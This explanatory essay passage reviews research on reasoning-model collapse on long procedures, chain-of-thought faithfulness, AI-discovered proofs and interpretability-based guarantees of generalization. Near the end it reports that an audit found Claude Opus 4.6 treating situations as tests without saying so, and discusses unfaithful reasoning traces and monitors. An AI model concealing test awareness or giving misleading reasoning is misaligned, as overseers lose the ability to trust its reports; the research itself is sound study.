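### Output limits and impossible crossings

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) attributed the collapse mostly to test design. At about ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token answer can hold the solution for 12 disks but not for 13. The collapse came well before that limit, and Lawsen argued that the models were cutting long answers short. In one replication, a model wrote that the pattern continued but that it would stop there to keep the answer from getting too long.

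That explanation does not fit the errors that Shojaee and colleagues describe in a revised version of their paper. The full list of moves for eight disks takes only about 2,550 tokens, and the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255. Stopping early would leave the list unfinished, but it would not explain an illegal move so near the start.

Lawsen also correctly pointed out that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet the original study counted these puzzles as failures. Shojaee and colleagues dropped the unsolvable puzzles and noted that most of the models had already collapsed at three pairs.

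Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. They nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran only a few trials. The result shows that the models could state the method, but it's weak evidence that they worked it out, because the program is a standard textbook exercise that a model could recall.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both objections with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They kept each answer short by asking for only a few moves at a time and starting each new prompt from the position reached so far. The model still began to fail at around eight disks, which suggests that output length is not the whole explanation. When they used only solvable River Crossing puzzles, however, the model reliably solved ones with as many as 100 pairs and a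 boat for four. The hardest puzzles had only four or five pairs and a boat for three.

With a boat that holds four, one pair can stay on board and ferry the other pairs across one at a time, so every actor is always with their own agent. This simple routine takes 197 crossings for 100 pairs but requires no search. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of difficulty. A reasoning model from 2025 could keep up a repetitive procedure for about 200 steps.

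### Slips, hard steps and guesses

Because each extra disk doubles the number of moves, even rare errors make the success rate fall steeply. With an independent 1 per cent chance of error per move, a solver would complete the puzzle 73 per cent of the time with five disks, 8 per cent with eight and less than 1 per cent with nine. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) fits a model of this kind to a version of the puzzle with randomly labelled disks. A collapse in accuracy is therefore compatible with a solver following the correct procedure but making occasional errors.

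Independent slips do not fully explain the failures. They should put the first error at about the same move on average, however many disks there are, but Claude's first error came before move 50 with 12 disks and after move 100 with ten. Unlucky token choices were not the main cause either. When Shojaee and colleagues removed the randomness from DeepSeek-R1's choice of tokens, it failed completely at eight disks, where it had succeeded 18 per cent of the time with randomness.

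In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the best strategy and asked for one move per prompt, showing only the current position. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate on any move was at most 8 per cent. In Checker Jumping, it got most moves right almost every time, but in larger puzzles it failed on a few moves more than half the time. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern with 15 checkers on each side. Asking several times and taking the most common answer did not help on these few moves, because the model kept giving the same wrong answer.

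These weak spots suggest something closer to a set of heuristics that covers most positions than to a strategy applied equally well everywhere. Different models mostly struggled with different moves, so the difficulty does not lie in the positions themselves. But the models did better on these moves when they had to write out the next eight moves instead of one. A method that combined several such forecasts raised o4-mini's success rate with 13 checkers on each side from zero to 76 per cent. The model could therefore often apply the strategy even at its weak spots when it wrote out more moves at a time.

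The shrinking chains of thought have a parallel in work by the group of Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google. Petty, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RELIC*, gave models a made-up grammar and asked whether it could produce a particular string of symbols. Suppose the rules are

S → A B, A → x A, A → x, B → y

Starting from S, one can replace A with x A any number of times, so the grammar produces xy, xxy and xxxy but not xyy. The test grammars had hundreds of rules, and the strings had up to 50 symbols. The researchers generated the grammars at random, so no model could have memorized the answers.

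Most models did well on small grammars and short strings, but all fell to about chance on the largest grammars. OpenAI's o3 did best, averaging 70 per cent accuracy, where guessing gives 50. With the standard method, doubling the length of a string multiplies the work by about eight. The models' chains of thought grew far more slowly, peaked at roughly a tenth of the permitted length and then became shorter.

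Petty and colleagues had GPT-5 sort the written reasoning of three GPT-4.1 models. On short strings, the models often tried to derive the string from the rules. On longer ones, they mostly appealed to features such as the string's length. One model correctly rejected a string, but only because it lacked a symbol that wasn't in the grammar at all. A model that fails on long strings may therefore still have a valid procedure that it doesn't use. Because o3's reasoning is hidden, Petty and colleagues infer its switch to guessing only from the amount of text.

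### Models since GPT-5.5

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on nine puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi. GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro generally reached higher difficulty levels than the older models before failing.

In July 2026, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the Apple results were wrong. He blamed a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem, and suggested revisiting the results. He did not provide a new test, and the closest published test uses a different task.

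Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, had models reconstruct a hidden formula one term at a time. The formula turns a row of 0s and 1s into a single output by adding its terms modulo 2, so that 1 + 1 = 0. Each term has a switch and three variables out of a set of 12, and equals 1 only if the switch and all three variables are 1. The model receives the terms found so far and 32 new rows, and has to name the three variables in the next term. It must subtract the known terms from each row's output. For example, if the known terms add up to 0 and the output is 1, the next term must equal 1, so all three of its variables are 1 in that row.

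| Correct answers | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 | Sol with code | Opus with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 known terms | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 known terms | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 known terms | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 49 of 50 |

About half the switches are on in each row, so 15 known terms require up to about 240 small checks, 127 require about 2,000 and 255 require about 4,000. Hanoi puzzles with 8, 11 and 12 disks take similar amounts of work. Models that could write and run code had little trouble, so they understood the task. Without code, they could not do the calculation reliably at the larger sizes.

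Bubeck's statement is therefore too broad if it means that newer models no longer collapse on long procedures. But it could still be true of the Tower of Hanoi, where each move changes only one disk. GPT-6.1 Sol nearly always got 1,000-digit sums right without code, which also gives the statement some support. The length at which a model fails clearly depends on the task, and for some tasks it has increased greatly since 2025.

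### Whether the written steps produce the answer

In the Tower of Hanoi, the written moves are the answer, whereas in most other problems the answer follows a chain of thought and might not depend on it.

Writing out steps should help in theory. Nwadike and colleagues point out that a model can get around its fixed number of layers by writing down an intermediate result and reading it back, so the number of steps can grow with the problem. They conclude that evaluators should judge the written steps as well as the answer, checking that the steps are valid and that they reflect how the model reached its answer.

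Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University tested how closely the two are connected. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained transformers with about 380 million weights to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The training examples included traces, records of the search that a standard algorithm called A* had carried out. A* repeatedly explores the cell with the lowest value of

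f = steps from the start + estimated steps to the goal

If a cell is four steps from the start, and the goal is two columns and three rows away, then f = 4 + 5 = 9. The trace lists every cell that the algorithm considers or explores, so a program can check whether each entry is a valid step.

For some networks, the researchers swapped the traces between mazes. Each maze kept its correct path, but the trace before the path described the search of a different maze. When tested on new mazes, all of the networks wrote a trace and then a path, except one trained on paths alone.

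| Traces in training | Type of maze | Correct paths, per cent | Valid traces among correct paths, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No loops | 10.0 | |
| Correct | No loops | 79.9 | 97.7 |
| Swapped | No loops | 83.3 | 0 |
| Correct | Loops allowed | 56.2 | 81.1 |
| Swapped | Loops allowed | 89.1 | 0 |

Writing a trace helped a great deal, even when the trace had nothing to do with the maze. Even networks trained on correct traces sometimes wrote an invalid trace and then a correct path. This happened more often after reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct paths. For the network in the fourth row, the share of correct paths rose from 56 to 89 per cent, while the share of those correct paths that had a valid trace fell from 81 to 43 per cent.

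When only some of the training traces were swapped, accuracy fell at first and then recovered as the share of swapped traces grew. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), a position paper from the same group, suggests that a consistent pattern may matter more than what the traces mean. Alternatively, networks trained on correct traces may rely on them and so repeat their errors, while those trained on swapped traces may learn to ignore them and use the extra tokens for hidden calculation. The study did not examine the networks' activity, so its results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

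A 2024 study at New York University found that strings of dots could work in place of a readable chain of thought, according to Quanta Magazine. Extra tokens give a transformer more positions at which to calculate in parallel. But a dot is the same whatever the model has just worked out, so it can't carry a result from the last layer back to the first, as a written digit can. Dots can therefore replace a chain of thought only when the problem doesn't need a long series of dependent steps.

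*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) scored each step that existing reasoning models write by its causal effect on the answer. It found that steps that matter are often interleaved with steps that barely do. Quanta Magazine reports that between 30 and 60 per cent of steps had minimal impact when open models answered mathematics questions. The method may miss some ways in which steps matter. For instance, if a model writes the same intermediate result twice, removing either copy may change nothing, although the answer depends on having one of them.

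On these figures, 40 to 70 per cent of the steps did matter. How much the written steps matter probably depends on the problem, since models that can multiply short numbers without writing out steps fail on longer ones. A model can therefore need a chain of thought to reach an answer even when the chain is an unreliable record of how the model found it.

### Approximate retrieval

Kambhampati explains results of this kind as approximate retrieval from the model's training data, which he places between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. He sees a reasoning model as a language model with more specific training and "no extra magic". In his view, the chain of thought fills the context with text that makes a correct answer more likely to come next, much as a person might mumble to jog their memory, and does not describe a process of reasoning.

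The hypothesis also offers a reason why these models have improved most in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers and give training a clear signal. The model is trained on many examples of successful steps and learns to combine similar ones into output that a checker can accept or reject. Kambhampati thinks it usually does not learn the underlying algorithm. He attributes the collapse in the Apple study to limits in a model's training and in its ability to follow steps.

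The approximate retrieval hypothesis fits the swapped traces and the tasks that newer models still fail, but it is less clear what result would count against it. In the terms used here, approximate retrieval is exemplar retrieval applied to steps instead of whole answers. If the steps can be as small as "add two digits and a carry", and the model can combine them correctly in new ways, the hypothesis is hard to distinguish from the claim that the model computes, since column addition also involves retrieving each single-digit sum from memory. To be testable, the hypothesis has to predict which combinations of steps a model will get wrong.

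It does not follow from the maze experiments either. A network has no stored solution to a 30 × 30 maze that it has never seen. If it finds the right path after writing an irrelevant trace, the trace is not the procedure that produced the path, but the network may have used another one internally.

### Proofs that were not in the training data

In 2026, AI systems solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades, so the solutions could not have been in their training data. In May, an OpenAI reasoning model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points at the corners of a unit square give four such pairs, and rearranging them into two unit equilateral triangles that share a side gives five. Erdős thought the maximum number of such pairs grows only slightly faster than n. *OpenAI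 shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (The Decoder, May 2026) reports that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had refuted the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, such as the one that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). A determinant calculated from a map's derivatives measures how much the map stretches space around each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map must undo the first. The example map has determinant 1, and the map that sends (x, y) to (x − y², y) undoes it. Checking a counterexample only requires calculating the determinant and finding two points that the map sends to the same place.

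In November, AI was used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture with consequences for how primes are distributed. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (LessWrong, December 2026), djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined.

A lookup table can't explain these results, because it has no entry for a proof that does not yet exist. The most-discussed problems in mathematics could hardly have a forgotten answer in an old journal, though an obscure question might. The simplest form of exemplar retrieval, copying the solution to a similar problem with small changes, is also unlikely, because specialists knew the neighbouring results well and had tried to extend them for decades.

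The models could still have combined known methods. Every step of a new proof may appear in the literature, with only the selection and order being new, like the new combinations of familiar commands in SCAN. Kambhampati's idea of stitching steps together would apply here. But mathematicians also build most proofs from known methods, and much of the difficulty is choosing ones that will work together. Anyone who attributes the new proofs to retrieval therefore has to explain how the model chose its methods so well.

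One possible answer is search with checking, in which a system generates many attempts and discards those that fail. If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of success, a thousand independent attempts have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one proof. The public then sees only the successful proof.

Blind search is not enough for a problem like the Jacobian conjecture. Three polynomials in three variables, each of degree up to seven, have 360 coefficients in total. Even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10^172 combinations. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. His remark does not rule out a search in which the model narrows the candidates to those that look promising.

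Djbinder found that counterexamples made up only a fifth of AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. This is evidence against the idea that AI succeeds mainly by guessing objects that are easy to check, since most of its results should then be counterexamples. The evidence is not conclusive, because a model could also guess at proofs and use proof-checking software to reject the faulty ones. Bubeck indicated that the unit distance proof came from the model's own chain of thought, without such software, although a model can still try ideas and abandon them within a single chain of thought.

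The new proofs are also not evidence of an algorithm in the sense used here. Logicians showed in the 1930s that no procedure can decide for every mathematical statement whether it has a proof. A program that lists all possible proofs in order of length would eventually reach any that exists, but it would take far too long for a difficult theorem. In practice, people and machines have to use heuristics to find a proof and exact rules to check it.

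The proofs and the puzzle results do not contradict each other, because a mathematician needs to find a proof only once, whereas the Apple study measured how often a model carried out a known procedure without a mistake. A model that succeeded once in a thousand attempts would score close to zero on the Tower of Hanoi but could still settle a famous conjecture.

To learn more about how a model found a proof, researchers would need to know how many attempts it made and what it wrote along the way. For the unit distance problem, OpenAI released a summary of the chain of thought, which two experts had rewritten with the help of another OpenAI model. OpenAI has not published its models' raw reasoning since 2024, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic have adopted the same policy. Outside researchers therefore can't remove steps from the original text to see which ones the proof depended on.

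## When evidence about mechanism justifies trust on unfamiliar inputs

A mathematician can trust a new proof without knowing how a model found it, by checking the proof itself. Most answers that people want from a model come with no such check, so people have to base their trust on the model's record on earlier questions or on knowledge of how it works.

### What a thousand correct answers establish

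Suppose a model answers 1,000 test questions without a mistake. If its true error rate is p, the probability of such a run is (1 − p)^1000, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.003. A tester can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 0.3 per cent. The tester would need about three million correct answers in a row to show in the same way that the rate is below one in a million.

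The calculation holds only for questions from the same source as the test. In about one in two billion random sums of two ten-digit numbers, the last column produces a carry and the other nine each add up to 9, so the carry runs through all ten columns. A test of 1,000 random sums will almost certainly include none of these, so a model could get every such sum wrong and still have a perfect score. The bound of 0.3 per cent would be useless to someone who mostly needs sums of this kind.

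McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, showed that networks with similar test scores can generalize very differently. They trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies differed only in the random starting weights of their final part and in the order of the training examples. On ordinary test sentences, their accuracy ranged from 83.6 to 84.8 per cent. On pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second, it ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent.

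D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave this problem its usual name, underspecification, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Training is underspecified if it can produce many networks that do equally well on familiar inputs but behave differently on unfamiliar ones. A developer who tests one network on unfamiliar inputs and then retrains it in the same way therefore has to test the new network too. McCoy and colleagues suggest that less variable results may require network designs that favour some solutions over others from the start.

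### Telling tied networks apart from the inside

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up that grouped the 100 networks by the basin their weights were in. A basin is a region of low-loss weight settings, separated from other such regions by settings with higher loss. Grouping the networks this way nearly matched grouping them by performance on reordered sentences, which their ordinary test scores did not reveal. The networks in one basin made some use of grammar, while those in the other mostly treated a sentence as an unordered collection of words.

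A network's activity on familiar inputs can also help predict its behaviour on unfamiliar ones. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) compared many networks on two tasks, forming English questions and deciding whether brackets balance. In the second task, a network that only counts brackets would wrongly accept ")(", which has one of each. Networks whose attention picked out violations of the nesting were more likely to follow the nesting rule on unfamiliar inputs. Ablation suggested that this attention pattern sometimes worked against the behaviour it predicted, so a pattern can be useful for prediction even when it doesn't cause the behaviour.

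Such a prediction depends on having already tested similar networks on unfamiliar inputs, because otherwise nobody would know which basin or attention pattern was the good sign. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, also point out that most circuit studies examine a single model. A researcher who finds a circuit in GPT-2 small usually does not know whether it exists in the next larger version or in a copy trained from different starting weights.

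An explanation can also look convincing when there is nothing to explain. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it ran many comparisons without correcting for false positives. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem in AI research, where probes and even causal methods can produce plausible accounts of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The paper recommends testing every finding against an explicit alternative hypothesis.

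### How long a test would have to be

For some networks, testing a finite set of inputs could in principle show how the network behaves at every length. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) proves this for transformers that have no position encodings and round every number to one of a fixed set of values. If two such transformers agree on every input up to a certain length C, they agree on all inputs. If one of them is known to be correct, this agreement shows that the other is correct too.

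Rounding leaves such a network with a limited number of internal states. Each token it reads either leaves the state unchanged or moves the network to a new one, and the network can never return to an earlier state. Suppose two networks disagree on a very long input. Deleting every token that changed neither network's state gives a shorter input on which they still disagree. Each remaining token changes at least one network's state, and at most C such changes are possible, so the shorter input has at most C tokens. Therefore, if the networks agree on every input up to length C, they also agree on all longer inputs.

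Kripke's sceptic could always find another function that fitted the same finite set of answers. Here the alternatives are limited to what a network of a given size can compute, so a finite set of answers can exclude all of them. The set may be enormous, however. Henry and colleagues give two formulas for C, of which the smaller value applies. One is

C = the number of ways to choose s items from rL + s

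where s is the number of different symbols, L is the number of layers and r is a constant that depends on the rounding. If rL were only 100, this would give 5,151 for two symbols but about 2 × 10^40 for 50 symbols. Language models use tens of thousands of different tokens. The other formula grows exponentially with the width of the attention heads.

Checking that the networks agree on every input is impractical even for a small C. With two symbols and C = 100, there are about 2.5 × 10^30 inputs to check. Henry and colleagues also proved a version for random inputs. In this example, if two networks disagree on at most 1 per cent of random strings of up to 271 symbols, they disagree on less than 3 per cent however far the maximum length increases. About 300 random tests without a disagreement would support the 1 per cent figure with 95 per cent confidence. But random strings rarely contain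 special cases such as a long run of carries, so this guarantee, like an ordinary test, can miss disagreements on those cases.

Very long test inputs are sometimes unavoidable. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a one-layer transformer that accepts a string only if it contains at least 2^p copies of the letter a, where p is roughly the number of bits the network uses for each number. With p = 16, that means 65,536 copies, and on every shorter string the network behaves exactly like one that rejects everything.

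For transformers that do not round inside their attention layers, Yang and colleagues proved that no program can calculate a sufficient test length from the size of the network, even for networks with only two layers. They showed that for any polynomial equation, there is such a transformer that accepts exactly the strings representing whole-number solutions, so it rejects every string if the equation has none. If a program could calculate a sufficient test length, one could check all strings up to that length and find out whether the equation has a solution. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no program can decide this for every equation.

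These results concern the worst case, and a particular network may be much easier to test. Unlike the RASP-L conjecture, they explicitly link a network's size to the length of the test. But Henry and colleagues acknowledge that their constants are too large to give realistic numbers for actual models, and their main results leave out the position encodings that most language models use.

The theory is more useful as advice on training. Random strings barely as long as C rarely take a network through all its possible state changes, so most of them reveal little about longer inputs. With two symbols and C = 20, doubling the length of the training strings from 20 to 40 cuts the number of strings needed for the guarantee by a factor of at least 500,000. In experiments with ordinary training on three kinds of task, longer strings also often reduced the number of examples needed.

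### Proofs that use a known mechanism

Researchers who know how a network works may be able to prove how accurate it is without testing every input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks learned to give more attention to larger numbers and to copy the numbers they attended to. Raising a number by 1 multiplied its share of attention by about 3.4, so in the list 20, 50, 53, 7, the number 53 gets about 41 times as much attention as 50.

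There are about 16.8 million possible lists, few enough for a computer to run the network on all of them. A shorter proof uses the structure of the attention layer. For the list above, if the network is right on all lists made up of 53, 7 and 20 and all lists made up of 53, 7 and 50, it is also right on the original. Even shorter proofs can treat many smaller numbers together, because attention depends almost entirely on a number's size.

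| Method of proof | Guaranteed accuracy, per cent | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 99.92 | 140 trillion |
| Check only lists with up to three different numbers | 95.3 | 34 million |
| Also use how attention depends on size | 70.2 | 2 million |
| The same, with a cruder limit on one component | 0.0003 | 2 million |

The networks are equally accurate in every row, and only how much of that accuracy the proof can guarantee changes. In an ordinary ablation, researchers might replace the activity they cannot explain with an average, but in a proof they have to assume it takes whatever value would do the most harm. Small unexplained errors in several weight matrices may largely cancel out in practice, but the proof has to allow for the worst combination. In one case, this worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee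 worthless. Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel out.

This strictness is also an advantage, because a mistaken account of the mechanism leads to a weak guarantee instead of a false one. The method is therefore much less likely to mislead than a plausible story about a random network. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents the method as a way to assess any causal explanation of a network, however that explanation was produced.

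The proofs in the table assume that all lists are equally likely, but Gross and colleagues note that the method extends easily to other distributions. Someone whose lists mostly contain numbers close together could therefore get a separate guarantee for those lists, even if they were rare in training. A single test score cannot be converted into such a guarantee. The user still has to specify the new inputs and what counts as a correct answer, and the guarantee does not cover lists of five numbers or lists containing the number 64, because these networks cannot take them as input.

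### How far this reaches in the largest models

Nobody has a comparable proof for a leading language model, and some of the researchers best placed to explain such models have changed their aims. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced in December that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-standing focus on fully understanding neural network mechanisms and now prioritizes work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Lindsey attributes the change partly to a growing need to understand why models misbehave and to catch them when they do. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

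Anthropic also made the change because newer models can do more without writing down their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so reading its chain of thought reveals less. The team therefore wants tools that inspect a model's activity directly while it works.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that uses two copies of a language model. One learns to turn a piece of internal activity into a written description, and the other learns to reconstruct the activity from that description. The better the reconstruction, the more information about the activity the description must contain. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model treated a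 situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. The training does not directly reward descriptions for being faithful or even understandable, so the researchers checked these findings by other methods.

A monitor of this kind only has to detect a problem when it occurs, as probes can sometimes do for carry errors. It does not have to predict how a model will handle every unfamiliar input.

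Cammarata, of Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers have misread evidence as showing that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. He believes, as a working hypothesis, that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights. If he is right, explaining large models will become much easier, but understanding individual neurons would still not be enough to justify trust on unfamiliar inputs. Researchers could describe each neuron in Llama's addition circuit as a heuristic, but they had to study the neurons together to learn how they produce a sum. A proof would also have to assume the worst case for every neuron that nobody understands.

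*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes detecting generalization failures as a significant challenge for interpretability. It suggests looking for changes to an input after which a model still behaves as it should. For addition, one might test whether the same two digits and carry give the same result in every column. If they do, tests on short numbers would provide more evidence about how the model handles long ones, at least for that step.

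### Whether the mechanism matters if the answers are right

Mitchell and Bubeck gave Quanta Magazine different views on how much a model's mechanism matters. Bubeck said he aims to build models that solve important problems and speed up research. He finds it more productive to discuss what models can do than to discount their achievements because of how they work. Mitchell wants models to give right answers for the right reasons so that people can trust them, including in fields where nobody can easily check the results.

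They disagree less than this suggests. When asked how much the mechanism matters, Mitchell said it depends and gave the example of AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting protein shapes. Nobody knows exactly which statistical associations it uses, but its predictions seem to work. Scientists can also check a predicted shape against a laboratory measurement, although measuring takes far longer than predicting.

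Software can check some answers immediately. According to Kambhampati, current AI systems work well partly because ordinary programs often guide the model and verify its output. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, for example, uses the proof checker Lean. If Lean accepts a proof, the proof is valid whether the model retrieved it, guessed it or derived it. A model that is wrong nine times out of ten will waste time, but Lean will reject its invalid proofs. People only have to check that the formal statement expresses what they wanted to prove.

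Tests of computer code usually provide weaker protection because they cover only some inputs. Suppose a set of tests accepts every correct program and rejects 95 per cent of faulty ones. Then

share of accepted programs that are correct = a / (a + 0.05 × (1 − a))

where a is the share of the model's programs that are correct before testing. On familiar tasks with a = 0.9, 99.4 per cent of the accepted programs are correct. If a falls to 0.1 on unfamiliar tasks, the figure is only 69 per cent, although the tests are as good as before. An imperfect check therefore leaves users partly dependent on how well the model generalizes.

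Many questions have no check of this kind. A doctor who asks how to treat a patient with a rare combination of diseases cannot test the answer the way a programmer can run code, and the outcome for one patient may not reveal whether the advice was good. Bubeck's emphasis on usefulness works best where users can quickly detect wrong answers. The doctor has to judge whether to trust the model, and the model's record on common diseases is weak evidence if it might have relied on associations that don't apply to this patient.

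### A correct algorithm that a model fails to use

Finding the right mechanism would still not be enough to guarantee the right answer. Linzen told Quanta Magazine that people want a system to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls this reasoning. Two things can go wrong, since the model may not select the algorithm for a given input and may make a mistake while carrying it out. A simple formula separates them:

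accuracy = u × r^n + (1 − u) × h

Suppose a model has learned an algorithm that takes 100 steps, and it has a 99.99 per cent chance of getting each step right. If it uses the algorithm on 99 per cent of familiar inputs and is right half the time on the rest, its accuracy is 98.5 per cent. On unfamiliar inputs, it might use the algorithm only 40 per cent of the time and be right in 10 per cent of the other cases. Its accuracy would then be 45.6 per cent, even though it executes the algorithm just as well.

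Language models show both problems. Some failed to complete the Tower of Hanoi even when the prompt included the algorithm, and many that could add numbers written in digits failed when the same numbers were written as words. Circuit studies can easily miss the second problem if they use only prompts that the model answers correctly, because on those prompts the model has already selected a method that works. Nikankin and colleagues used only such prompts to locate their arithmetic circuits.

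Knowing the circuit can help even when nobody knows the right answer to a new problem, because a monitor can check whether the circuit is active. De Varda and colleagues' results on sums written in digits and in words suggest that low activity is a good reason to distrust an answer, while high activity is much weaker evidence that the answer is right.
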